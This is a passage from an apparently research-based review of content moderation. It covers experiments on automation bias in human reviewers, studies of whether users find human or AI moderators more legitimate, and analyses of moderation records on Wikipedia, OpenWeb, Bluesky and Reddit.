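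People were most easily misled when the software wrongly suggested a closely related provision, and found it easier to reject an irrelevant one. Many moderation errors are of the first kind, as when software flags the village video as terrorist propaganda.

The accuracy tests compared the two kinds of assistance with each other, so they show how much presentation matters but not how accuracy compares with unaided reporting. Two trained coders rated the participants' written justifications for their choices and found no reliable difference between the three groups. When the software suggested a provision that was too broad, most people in both assisted groups also chose a severe penalty for the post. An interface that helps someone pick the right rule may therefore still leave the user without the good explanation or proportionate response they are owed.

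Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, try to show people only what a recommendation leaves out. They define the value of a hint as

value = best expected result with the recommendation and the hint − best expected result with the recommendation alone

A hint that repeats the reasons behind the recommendation scores zero on this measure, however convincing it sounds. For the village video, "this footage matches known propaganda" would score zero, while "the caption calls for the attackers' prosecution" would score highly. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to produce high-scoring hints, and these improved people's decisions in a preregistered study of content moderation. But the measure assumes that reviewers use the information perfectly, so a high-scoring hint can still fail if a hurried reviewer ignores it.

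### Working moderators

Crowdworkers who learned a policy a few minutes earlier may depend on the machine more than people who apply it every day. Calabrese and colleagues note that published research with real moderators is scarce, but for their own experiment they recruited 25 moderators from Snapchat, none of them new to the job. Each judged 2,400 posts for hate speech, which took roughly 12 hours per person at an average of about 18 seconds per post.

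Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with structured explanations. The structured explanations marked the relevant words in the post and labelled the part each played, such as the target of an attack or a dehumanising comparison. The order of the three formats varied between moderators. The researchers took the explanations from a dataset annotated by people, because the best available model made too many mistakes, and then added deliberate errors. In each set of 800, 80 posts broke no rule but came with a false explanation where the format included one, and another 80 did break a rule but came with the wrong reasons.

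Rule text had no effect on speed. Most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt, which makes sense for people who know the policy by heart. Structured explanations saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which would come to about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. With these explanations, 36% of moderators became significantly faster, 12% became slower, and the rest did not change significantly. All three who slowed down had seen the structured format first, and many of the moderators said the posts differed from those they usually handle, so the slowdown may reflect time spent getting used to the material.

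Accuracy did not change significantly with either format. Calabrese and colleagues also checked the two groups of 80 posts with planted errors separately and again found no significant change. These checks are more informative than the overall score because 90% of the posts broke a rule, so someone who approved every flag would have been right 90% of the time. This is the best experimental evidence that experienced moderators can use a flawed tool without adopting its mistakes.

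But it is one study of 25 people, and the lack of a significant effect does not rule out a modest one. The moderators also had far more time per post than the few seconds that Wagner described, so the experiment cannot show whether they would resist the machine's errors under a demanding quota. The "correct" labels came largely from crowdworkers. Unaided moderators matched those labels between 73% and 92% of the time, and the moderators were probably right in some of the mismatches.

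### Suggestions that strengthen some biases and weaken others

A suggestion can distort a decision even when the reviewer does not copy it. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people which side they supported in 70 disputes each between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. The researchers had altered many of the statements by adding a detail to one side, such as a threat, an offer of compensation or a claim that the platform's rules supported that side.

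Half of the participants worked unaided. Five kinds of detail made them more likely to side with the merchant, the more powerful party, often even when the detail appeared in the customer's statement. These were claims about rules, threats, compensation, technical language and extra length. In interviews, participants described a merchant's threat as official and a customer's as emotional.

The other half saw a suggested verdict with reasons. They believed it came from an AI, but the researchers had written it from the judgements of crowd moderators. Four of the five biases weakened, and technical language no longer had a significant effect. Participants said the suggestions drew their attention back to the points in dispute. Suggestions that criticised one side's argument moved people towards the customer, but those that only praised the favoured side had no significant effect.

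However, the bias from claims about rules became stronger, and a new one appeared. People who were shown suggestions favoured statements that contained a link to an authority, even though the link led to no content. One participant considered such statements more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", but no AI had verified them. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a flag that cites a clause of the platform's policy may assume that the software has already checked whether the clause applies.

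Some of these results may be due to chance, because each group had only 25 people and there were ten kinds of detail to test. A strict correction for ten comparisons would require a *p* value below 0.005. Only the effects of threats and compensation would meet that threshold among unaided participants, and only those of rule claims, links and compensation would among participants who saw suggestions. The new bias is therefore better supported than several of the old ones. Its cause is less clear, because no group saw the same suggestions presented as human advice. The results may reflect the suggestions' content as much as the belief that an AI had produced them.

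### Deciding in advance where the model may act

In all of these experiments, people saw the machine's output one case at a time. Under conditional delegation, a person instead decides beforehand which kinds of post the model can act on alone. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), with 240 crowdworkers and a classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018.

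Participants searched a large set of comments for a keyword, looked at how the model had classified the comments containing it, and decided whether to trust the model on them. If they did, they added the keyword as a rule, and the system would then report a comment only if it contained the keyword and the model predicted that it was toxic. A comparison group wrote simpler rules, like those volunteer moderators use on Reddit, which report every comment containing a given word. The word "you" worked well when combined with the model's predictions, because the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. As a simple rule it would be useless, because it would report countless harmless comments.

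Half of the participants worked with Wikipedia comments similar to those in the model's training data. For this group, delegation had higher precision (the share of reported comments that were toxic) than either the model alone or the simple keyword rules. These participants, who had no expertise in moderation, thus achieved synergy in the strict sense, though only on precision.

The other half worked with Reddit comments, which were unfamiliar to the model. It performed much worse on these, and even at a threshold of 0.93 its precision was only 0.58, or about two wrong reports for every three correct ones. Delegation again did better than the model alone, but no better than simple keyword rules. Some participants could also see a list of the words that most often influenced the model's predictions, and their combined rules were less precise than those of the keyword group. The researchers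 suggest that the list led people to focus on common swear words, which Reddit users often put in harmless comments.

That result shows how automation bias can enter before anyone reviews a post. Someone who is misled about a rule, rather than a single post, may repeat the mistake across thousands of posts that nobody checks. Delegation therefore needs testing on the platform's own material. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of their model on a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to switch it off because it raised too many false alarms.

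Precision also does not count the toxic comments that the system misses. In this experiment, comments that the rules did not cover stayed up. A real platform would need a plan for these comments, such as rules for sending uncertain ones to people.

### When people and machines beat either alone

Lai and colleagues' result on familiar data is unusual. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024, people and machines working together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does, the combinations scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the two. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, they scored 0.19 standard deviations above it, but there were so few of these studies that the difference could be due to chance.

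Vaccaro and colleagues found that the effect of combining people with AI depended mostly on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. So if a model makes fewer mistakes than reviewers on some type of post, having reviewers approve or reject its decisions will usually make those decisions less accurate. Reviewers are most likely to improve decisions where they are still more accurate than the model, perhaps on slang in a minority language or a caption that reverses the meaning of a video.

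This pattern appears across many studies but does not hold in every case. Carton's participants were far more accurate than the classifier, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their results. The experiments in the analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most concern older systems. Models have become much better since then, which has probably reduced the range of posts that people judge better than models do.

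A platform also cannot assume that people do better on the posts that are difficult for a model. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,854 American adults saw pairs of posts and chose the one more likely to break a policy resembling that of X, formerly Twitter. Six reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, judged the same pairs. When the choice was harder, people took longer and the models generated more text. This does not show that people and models make the same mistakes. But if the difficult posts are largely the same for both, a platform that sends reviewers every post on which the model is unsure may be sending them the posts on which they are also least reliable.

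In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. But in the 2026 update, which covers only generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more when it gave an explanation. Written explanations may be more useful than the highlights and scores of older systems, as the BiasX results would suggest, but the difference could also come from other features of the experiments that used them.

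### How closely the experiments resemble platform work

The experiments differ in who took part, how often the machine was wrong and what counted as a correct answer. In three of them, the "machine" was partly or wholly the researchers' own work.

| Study | Participants | Source of the machine's output | How often it was wrong | Source of the "correct" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | 480 crowdworkers | Recurrent neural network | 62.5% of comments | Opinions of other crowdworkers |
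| Lai and colleagues | 240 crowdworkers | BERT-based classifier | Varied by dataset | Existing labels in the datasets |
| Zhang and colleagues | 454 crowdworkers | GPT-3.5 | 17% of explanations | Dataset labels that the researchers had checked |
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 professional moderators | Human annotations with planted errors | 20% of posts | Mostly crowdworkers' labels |
| Li and colleagues | 50 adults familiar with review platforms | Suggestions written by the researchers | Not measured | None; the study measured shifts in support |
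| Sekwenz and colleagues | 450 online participants in Germany | AI suggestions with planted errors | One of two illegal posts | Scenarios drawn from German case law |

The error rates are probably the most serious difference between these experiments and everyday moderation. Researchers need many mistakes to measure how people respond to them, and people who keep finding mistakes have a reason to stay alert. A reviewer whose flags are nearly all correct has much less reason to. Most of the sessions were also short; Carton's participants needed only about eight minutes to judge their comments, while a moderator works a full shift. For both reasons, the experiments may understate automation bias in everyday work. Studies of systems in use, including one of flagging on Wikipedia, can help test this.

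Using crowdworkers could distort the results in either direction. They know the policy less well than professionals and may defer more readily to the software. They may also put less effort into using it well, and the 2026 meta-analysis found that they gained less from AI than other participants did. Calabrese's results suggest that professionals are harder to mislead, but confirming this would take more such studies, preferably with current language models and realistic time limits.

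Errors are also hard to define when the correct answer is itself a judgement. In the BiasX experiment, more liberal participants scored higher than more conservative ones. They may have been better at spotting subtle prejudice, or their views may have been closer to those of the researchers who had checked the labels. A platform that measures its reviewers against earlier moderators' decisions faces the same problem, because it will mark reviewers wrong when they correctly disagree with a bad decision.

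Most participants in these experiments saw only a post and the machine's judgement of it. Li and colleagues were the only ones to provide statements from the people involved. By Guo and colleagues' measure, what a user says on appeal could be the most valuable hint, but none of these experiments tested whether it helps reviewers overturn a wrong flag.

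## Experiments on whether users see human review as more accountable

Users may value the chance to reply to a decision even if their reply never helps a reviewer find a mistake. To find out whether users also care who decides, researchers show participants a moderation decision, vary who supposedly made it, and ask how fair or trustworthy it seems.

These experiments measure how accountable users think a platform is, and a platform can score well on that while failing all three tests. Suppose one platform tells the owner of the village video that a trained specialist has confirmed the removal, but the specialist spent three seconds on it and got it wrong. On another platform, software detects the error and restores the video overnight without notifying the owner. Users could easily trust the first platform more, even though only the second corrected its mistake.

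Perceptions still have practical effects. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* that people more readily accept unpopular decisions from institutions they regard as legitimate. Their example is the US Supreme Court's ruling on the disputed 2000 presidential election, which brought swift compliance and did no measurable damage to the court's standing.

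### When the notice names a person or a program

In *Common sense or censorship* (2021), Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a hateful or profane post, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it. The notice identified the moderator as either a member of the platform's staff (named John, Joost or Pedro, depending on the country) or an algorithm called ModerHate. Some notices said only that the post broke the platform's rules, some added a link to the rules, and some gave the specific reason.

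Participants rated the human and the algorithm about equally on fairness, legitimacy and trust. The researchers had expected people to find the algorithm less transparent, but it scored higher. The difference appeared only when the notice gave no further explanation, as the adjusted average ratings on a seven-point scale show:

| What the notice contained | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the post broke the rules | 4.90 | 4.66 |
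| A link to the rules | 5.00 | 5.02 |
| The specific reason | 5.26 | 5.33 |

Giving a specific reason raised the human moderator's score by 0.67 points and the algorithm's by 0.36. Both gains exceed the 0.24-point gap between the two when neither gave an explanation, so a platform that wants to seem transparent probably gains more from giving specific reasons than from having a human give them. Giving only a link to the rules made participants rate the removal as less fair than giving no explanation did, mainly when the moderator was an algorithm.

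The participants in the top row of the table had learned almost nothing about the decision, yet on average they rated its transparency above the midpoint of the scale, which included a statement that users get "detailed information" about the removal. Perhaps they wanted no more information because the post was plainly offensive. Facebook funded the study with an unrestricted gift but took no part in it.

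In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), Molina and Sundar also found that people trusted AI as much as humans on average. Their 676 participants used a system that classified posts containing hate speech or suicidal thoughts, and were told that an AI, a person or both made the decisions. Participants who thought of machines as accurate and objective trusted the AI more, and those who thought of machines as bad at nuance trusted it less, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*.

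Opposite reactions can therefore average out to no difference. In a companion paper, Molina and Sundar found that conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation, perhaps because they distrust the mainstream media and social media companies. According to Penn State, Molina suggested emphasising human involvement to people with a low opinion of AI moderators and the accuracy of AI to people with a high one. A platform could follow that advice by rewording its notices without changing its review process, so a resulting rise in trust would not be evidence that review had improved.

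Involving both a person and an AI did not reliably help either. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, asked 478 participants about removals of hate speech and found similar levels of trust and acceptance whoever had made the decision. When the notice included an explanation, participants trusted joint decisions more than those made by humans alone, which made them more willing to accept the verdict. This effect needs replicating because it appeared only when the hate speech targeted Muslims, not when it targeted gay people. It is also the opposite of what supporters of human review would predict, since trust rose when an AI was added to a human reviewer.

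### Ambiguous posts

Human involvement made more difference in an experiment by Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*. Participants spent two days on a realistic imitation of a social network, where they saw moderated comments, some plainly harsh and others ambiguous. The site attributed the moderation to other users or to an automated system, or did not identify the source. According to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, participants had more doubts about the AI's decisions and the system's accountability, but only when the comment was ambiguous.

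This experiment defined accountability as whether the system seemed to act in the best interest of all users, which is closer to goodwill than to accountability in Bovens's sense. A well-meaning platform could score highly even if nobody had the power to question it. The human moderators were fellow users, so the result may not apply to paid reviewers.

In a related experiment, Bhandari, Ozanne and colleagues found that participants who could see the source of moderation were less likely to flag a later harassing comment that nobody had moderated (*Do You Care Who Flagged This Post?*). They presumably thought that someone else would deal with it. A notice meant to reassure users about oversight might therefore reduce the reports that help a platform find what it has missed.

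### Agreement with the decision

Pan and colleagues compared several kinds of human moderator. They asked 93 American Facebook users to judge four decisions each, about posts chosen mainly because they had divided an earlier group of users. The survey attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users, but the researchers had picked each outcome at random. Participants then answered five questions, such as whether they trusted the process and whether it should have authority over such decisions. The researchers combined the answers into a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

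Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 points higher than juries. Contractors scored 0.78 points higher than algorithms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Contractors do much of the human review on large platforms, so this comparison matters most for everyday moderation. It gives little support to the idea that having a human reviewer is enough to make a decision more legitimate. In direct comparisons, 46% of participants named the contractor as the least impartial of the four, while 51% named the algorithm as the most impartial. A quarter expected contractors to carry out the platform's agenda.

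Participants' agreement with the outcome affected legitimacy scores much more than how the decision was made. Scores differed by about 7.4 points between people at opposite ends of a five-point scale of agreement. The difference between experts and algorithms was only about as large as the effect of one step on that scale. Pan and colleagues also found no sign that experts were especially good at getting people to accept decisions they disliked, which is when a platform most needs its process to seem legitimate.

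Much of that disagreement comes from politics. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed people in ten countries the same hateful post. Participants' ideology and views on free speech predicted what they wanted the platform to do about it. Someone who thinks the post should stay up will probably object to its removal whether a contractor or a classifier made the decision.

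Some of Pan's participants wanted people to check the software. Of the 28 who considered the algorithm the most trustworthy process, 11% (about three people) supported it only with checks and balances, and 7% (about two people) only with an appeal to a human. These numbers are too small to estimate how common such views are.

### A chance to respond

If users value a hearing for its own sake, offering an appeal should improve their view of a decision. Kristen Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several forms of appeal in a large online experiment. (Kristen Vaccaro is not the Vaccaro who led the meta-analyses of human–AI combinations.) Compared with having no appeal, no form of appeal made participants see automated decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

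The participants' written appeals suggest a reason. People disputed the decision itself, but they also objected to automation, the aims of moderation and the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal about whether one post broke one rule cannot resolve those broader objections, even if a careful person reads it. This gives some support to Douek's view that individual appeals leave the main decisions untouched, though appeals may still help the people who win them.

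Molina and Sundar tested a different kind of participation, in which some people saw a list of words that the AI used to classify posts and could add their own. Those who did so trusted the AI as much as a human editor, and the researchers attribute the effect of such feedback to a greater sense of agency. One likely reason this worked better than participation in Kristen Vaccaro's experiment is that these participants were helping to shape a system, while hers were contesting a decision that had gone against them. Adding words to a list also does not give anyone the chance to explain a particular post, as a hearing would.

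People can feel in control without having any actual control. Hsu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a slider for adjusting a social media feed might have placebo effects. One explanation they considered was that users value being able to take control even if they never do. An unused appeal button might please people for the same reason, although Kristen Vaccaro's results offer little evidence of this.

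*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes workshops in which members of communities harmed by moderation asked for better representation, clearer communication and more compassion. It discusses the case of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under its real-name policy. A reviewer who applied that policy faithfully might have repeated the mistake, but representation among the people who write the policy could have prevented it.

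It is less certain that compassion and communication require a human. Research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the fairness of a process apart from its result, identifies features such as having a voice, receiving an explanation and being treated with respect. Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023) review the literature in *Online Content Moderation* and argue that platforms can build these features into algorithmic decisions. If they are right, software could meet much of users' demand to feel heard, though someone would still need the power to act on what users say.

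### Why the results differ

The type of content probably explains part of the disagreement between these studies, but how ambiguous the content is seems to matter more than its subject. Gonçalves and colleagues expected people to prefer human moderators for hate speech, which takes more judgement to recognise than profanity, but found no such preference. But both of their posts were clear examples and the moderator was always right, so participants had little reason to want human judgement. People had more reason to want it in Ozanne's study, where the comments were ambiguous, and in Pan's survey, where the posts were disputed and expert panels did well.

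The village video is ambiguous in this way, so its owner might well prefer a human reviewer. But Pan's results suggest that the reviewer's apparent expertise would matter too, since ordinary contractors had no clear advantage over the algorithm even on disputed posts.

Explanations also change what people infer from the moderator's identity. When participants in the Gonçalves experiment were given no specific reason, they apparently relied on their assumptions about people and machines, and those assumptions mattered less when they were given one. This interpretation fits the experiments, but it relies on comparing studies that also differed in their participants, questions and definition of a human moderator. A single experiment that varied the ambiguity of the post, the explanation and the moderator would be a stronger test.

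### People with something to lose

Most of these participants were judging what happened to someone else's post. This was true even in *Who can say what*, where 1,586 participants read a public complaint from the person whose post a platform had removed. Researchers have good reason to use this design because, as Gonçalves and colleagues explain, it would be unethical to prompt participants to write hate speech so that researchers could remove it. But it makes the results weak evidence about people who lose their own posts, and weaker still about people who lose an account.

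Bystanders typically know only what the researchers show them, while the owner of the village video knows why she posted it and that the platform has misunderstood. Bystanders may also be more willing to support action against objectionable content than the people who posted it. They lose nothing themselves, and Pan's survey took only about 15 minutes, whereas someone locked out of an account with 70,000 followers may lose income and contacts and spend weeks trying to reach anyone at the company.

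It is hard to predict how that experience would change the results. Agreeing with the outcome already mattered more to bystanders than the process did, and a personal loss could widen that gap. But someone in serious trouble may care far more about reaching a person than a survey respondent does.

Samples of ordinary users also include relatively few of the people whom moderation affects most. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research finding that political conservatives, transgender people and African Americans experience removals more often than other users. That experience could make them more suspicious of a platform's reviewers, its software or both.

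Surveys of people whose content was actually removed avoid some of these problems. Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler (2025) surveyed 1,004 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, who had recently had content removed and 2,536 who had recently reported content, and combined their answers with nine months of activity records. According to *Psychology of Content Moderation*, a set of course notes on the study, users who considered moderation fairer later visited the site slightly more and reported more content, but had no fewer posts removed. Users cared about a fair outcome roughly as much as a fair process.

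These are correlations, so fairness may not have caused the differences in behaviour. Volunteer neighbours often review posts on Nextdoor, and the survey did not compare them with software. About a third of the users whose content was removed did not remember losing any, which suggests that many removals matter little to them. Losing an account would be much harder to forget, so even people's reactions to real removals of single posts may not reliably predict how they react to a ban.

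Attitudes to AI may also have changed since the main experiments. Gonçalves and colleagues collected their data in April 2020, and the experiments by Molina and Sundar, by Ozanne and by Pan were all published in 2022, mostly before chatbots were widely used. The AI moderators in these experiments mainly announced decisions. Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler suggest that a language model could instead answer users' questions about the rules, tell them who made a decision and help them write an appeal. Users might find such a system more accountable than a human reviewer who doesn't communicate with them, or they might resent having to argue with another machine.

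Platforms can test whether users see human review as more accountable better than outside researchers can, because platforms can vary the notices sent with real removals. Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler want companies to publish the results of such experiments, and point to one that Meta ran in 2021 on transparency about automation.

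## Studies of human and automated moderation in use

Platforms rarely publish tests of this kind, so research on working systems relies mostly on records outsiders can see. Wikipedia's records are unusually complete, because anyone can look up who made an edit, who undid it and when.

### What a flag changes on Wikipedia

Volunteers check each other's edits to Wikipedia and revert bad ones by restoring an earlier version of the page. A tool called RCFilters helps them choose which edits to check, but they still decide what to do about each one. It uses ORES, a machine-learning system that gives each edit a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. If the score passes a threshold, volunteers who have switched the tool on can see a coloured dot beside the edit. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange means "likely damaging" and red means "very likely damaging".

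Flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, so a simple comparison of the two would reveal little about the flag itself. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, instead compared edits whose scores fell within 0.03 of a threshold, in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. An edit just above a threshold is about as likely to be damaging as one just below it, but only the first gets a dot. The method, called regression discontinuity, allows for the gradual rise in reverts as scores increase and looks for a sudden jump at the threshold:

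log odds of a revert = *w* + *a*(*s* − *c*) + *f* × [*J* + *b*(*s* − *c*)]

Here *s* is the edit's score, *c* is the threshold and *w* is a baseline for each language edition. The variable *f* is 1 for a flagged edit and 0 for an unflagged one. *J* is the effect of the flag, and *a* and *b* describe the gradual trend on each side of the threshold.

At the yellow threshold, *J* was 1.23, which multiplies the odds of a revert by about 3.4. On English Wikipedia, a yellow flag raised the chance of a revert from about 6% to 17%, an orange flag from about 25% to 47%, and a red flag from about 73% to 80%.

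A flag could have this effect by alerting someone who would have missed the edit, or by persuading someone already looking at it that it was bad. Only the second would be automation bias, and the study cannot distinguish between the two. Volunteers left about 83% of the edits just above the yellow threshold in place, so they were not simply following the flags.

Volunteers tend to be suspicious of people who edit without an account, whom Wikipedia identified by an internet address during the study. Flags narrowed the gap between these editors and registered ones, as the average estimates for English Wikipedia show:

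| Threshold | Type of editor | Chance of a revert just below | Chance of a revert just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Just below the yellow threshold, volunteers were about three times as likely to revert an unregistered editor's work as a registered editor's work with a similar score. Flags drew volunteers' attention to edits by people they would otherwise have trusted. This was fairer in the sense that similar edits were treated more alike, but it happened because volunteers reverted registered editors much more often. They also reverted unregistered editors more often. At the red threshold, the flag had a slightly stronger effect on unregistered editors, but this is weaker evidence about people because bots on some editions revert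 edits automatically at that point.

Flags had the opposite effect for another sign of inexperience, the lack of a profile page. Among registered editors near the yellow threshold, a flag raised the chance of a revert from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a profile page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one. Flags may therefore reduce some biases and reinforce others, much as the suggested verdicts did in Li and colleagues' experiment on customer disputes.

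TeBlunthuis and colleagues also counted the reverts that a third editor later undid, which they treat as a sign that the revert was unfair. For edits by unregistered editors at the orange threshold, a flag reduced the share of reverts that were undone from 3.08% to 2.81%. They take this as evidence that flags made wrongful reverts less common. But flags also led to many more reverts. By the same estimates, 1,000 of these edits just below the threshold would produce 335 reverts, about 10 of them later undone, and 1,000 just above it would produce 502, with about 14 undone. Someone who had made a good edit may therefore have run a higher risk of losing it. Third editors also miss some unfair reverts, especially on pages that few people watch.

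The study is strong evidence that flags influence people in everyday work as well as in experiments, but weaker evidence about paid reviewers. Wikipedia's volunteers choose what to check, can skip a doubtful edit, and work in public, where anyone can undo their decisions. Paid reviewers have to work through an assigned list, and users cannot see or reverse what they do. These conditions could make paid reviewers defer more to flags, though their training and written rules could make them defer less.

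The effect on attention probably extends beyond Wikipedia, and could be larger on a commercial platform. Wikipedia volunteers can see unflagged edits in the same list as flagged ones, whereas a platform's reviewers may never see an unflagged post unless somebody reports it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether designers should use thresholds for this purpose, because nearly identical edits receive such different treatment. They suggest learning from Huggle, another Wikipedia tool, which ranks edits so that volunteers start with those most likely to be vandalism.

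### Routing and final decisions on OpenWeb

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) examined paid moderation of comments on news sites, using records from OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for publishers. It compared how OpenWeb's automated workflow first handled ten real comments from AOL's site with a professional moderator's final decision on each. There were two comments in each of five categories: violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and doxxing (exposing someone's private information).

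The workflow leaned towards publishing seven of the ten comments, and the professionals published five. They agreed on six. In three of the four disagreements, the professional blocked a comment that the workflow favoured publishing. In the fourth, a case of possible hate speech, the professional published a comment that the workflow had held back. The professionals were also stricter than the 863 registered users OpenWeb surveyed, who chose to leave the comments up about two thirds of the time.

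The workflow routed the comments without determining whether they broke the rules, so four disagreements in ten do not mean the software had a 40% error rate. A comment marked "publish and moderate" appears on the site, and a professional then checks it. If the professional blocks it, the process has worked as designed, although readers may have seen the comment in the meantime. Holding the comment until someone approves it would avoid that exposure but would also delay harmless comments.

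The sample would be unsuitable for estimating errors even if the workflow had produced verdicts, because OpenWeb and the researchers picked the comments as typical examples of each category, not at random. Even a random sample of ten would be compatible with a true disagreement rate from about 12% to 74%. The study also left out comments that never reached a professional, which could include the software's least visible mistakes.

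Barnoy also had no independent correct answer for each comment. In three of the four disagreements, most users sided with the workflow, but they saw each comment without its thread or article. Professionals also have to apply OpenWeb's policies and consider legal risks, while users could say what they would tolerate. The records do show that these moderators sometimes departed from the workflow, in both directions. That is inconsistent with pure rubber-stamping, but ten comments cannot show how often they departed from it or whether they were right.

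### Inferring human work from delays on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, lets outsiders see far more of its moderation. It publishes a log of the labels that its moderation service applies to posts, such as "porn" or "rude". Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app may hide the post, show a warning or just display the label. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10.7 million of these labels from 2025.

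To estimate which labels involved people, they measured the time between a post's creation and its label. They reasoned that software probably applied labels that appeared within seconds in large numbers, and that delays of hours or days pointed to people. They then compared the results with Bluesky's own transparency report for 2025:

| Label | Median delay | Middle half of delays | Bluesky's account of human involvement |
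|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 4.6 to 33.9 seconds | 18% applied manually |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 5.7 to 19.0 seconds | 8% applied manually |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 1.4 to 15.7 days | Applied manually |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 3.6 to 20.5 days | Applied manually |
| Sexual-figurative (sexual themes in art) | 10.8 days | 1.3 to 43.1 days | 0% applied manually |

Short delays are reliable evidence of automation. The median delay for "porn" was 5.5 seconds across about seven million posts, which no team of reviewers could achieve. Long delays are harder to interpret, because they include the time before anyone reports a post and the time it waits in a queue. Software that acts on reports or rescans old posts would also produce them.

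The "sexual-figurative" label illustrates the problem. The delays in applying it suggest human work, but Bluesky reported none for 2025, the year the labels in the study were applied. Singh and colleagues cite Bluesky's report for 2024, which said the label mostly resulted from appeals by users whose art the software had misclassified. That may be the right explanation, but the report covers the year before the labels in the study.

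The takedowns, too, may not have involved people reading each post. Half of them came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after posting, and only about 31,000 of some 210,000 takedown records were unique. The regular timing and many duplicates look more like a bulk operation against copied posts, although a person may have ordered it.

Even when a long delay reflects human work, it does not show how long the reviewer looked at the post or whether software had suggested the decision. The method can help identify where people are involved in a system that combines human and automated moderation, but it cannot distinguish careful review from quasi-automation.

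Bluesky confirms that people apply the "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels, which together made up only about 2.5% of the labels in the study. People therefore apply a small share of the system's labels, but they make many of the decisions that depend most on context.

The researchers also judged 1,000 labelled posts themselves. They agreed that the post was harmful in 90.3% of cases for the mainly automated labels and 75.5% for those they attributed mainly to people. For posts labelled "rude", the figure was only 50.9%. This does not show that Bluesky's moderators are less accurate than its software, because rudeness is harder to agree on than nudity. Nearly all the "rude" posts were also replies, and the researchers judged them without the surrounding conversation, which the moderators may have seen.

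The researchers found 27 harmful posts in a random sample of 1,000. Bluesky had labelled six of them (22%), all with automated labels. With so few harmful posts in the sample, the true share labelled could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 42%. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 harmful posts in categories where labelling depends mainly on people. These posts may never have reached a moderator.

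Bluesky's automated moderation missed some harmful images because of how it turns scores into labels. A commercial classifier scores each image on 128 visual features, and Bluesky's published rules, which may have changed since their release in 2024, use 16 of them. Singh and colleagues examined 336 unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones and found that 36 were harmful. In 22 cases, a relevant score was below the threshold. In the other 14, the classifier had given high scores only to features that the rules ignored. Adding reviewers at the end of the queue would not have corrected either fault.

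Software also applied a self-harm label to some posts containing an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which users had shared to protest against the erasure of slavery's history. Like the village video, the photograph resembled prohibited material but was shared for a different purpose.

In the data, Bluesky reversed about 207,000 labels on posts. The median time from posting to reversal was 21 hours for self-harm labels and 12 to 15 days for "rude" and "intolerant" labels. A reversal after two weeks may clear the user's record, but it comes too late for a post about that day's news.

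### The work that automation creates on Reddit

On Reddit, volunteers run individual communities and set up much of the automation. Their main tool is Automoderator, which applies rules such as "filter any post containing this word". For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 moderators about the tool and worked as moderators for over a year.

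A keyword rule catches every use of a word, whatever the writer means by it. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), which reported on the research, described how the tool would flag posts discussing Donald Trump's comment about grabbing a woman's genitals because they quoted the offensive language. Frustrated users then had to ask moderators to restore the posts. Automoderator spared volunteers from reading a great deal of abuse, but they now had to find and undo its mistakes.

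According to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), Reddit's moderation queue is the only place where moderators can systematically review what Automoderator has filtered. Moderators can also deal with reported posts directly in a discussion, but someone who worked only that way could easily miss a faulty Automoderator rule.

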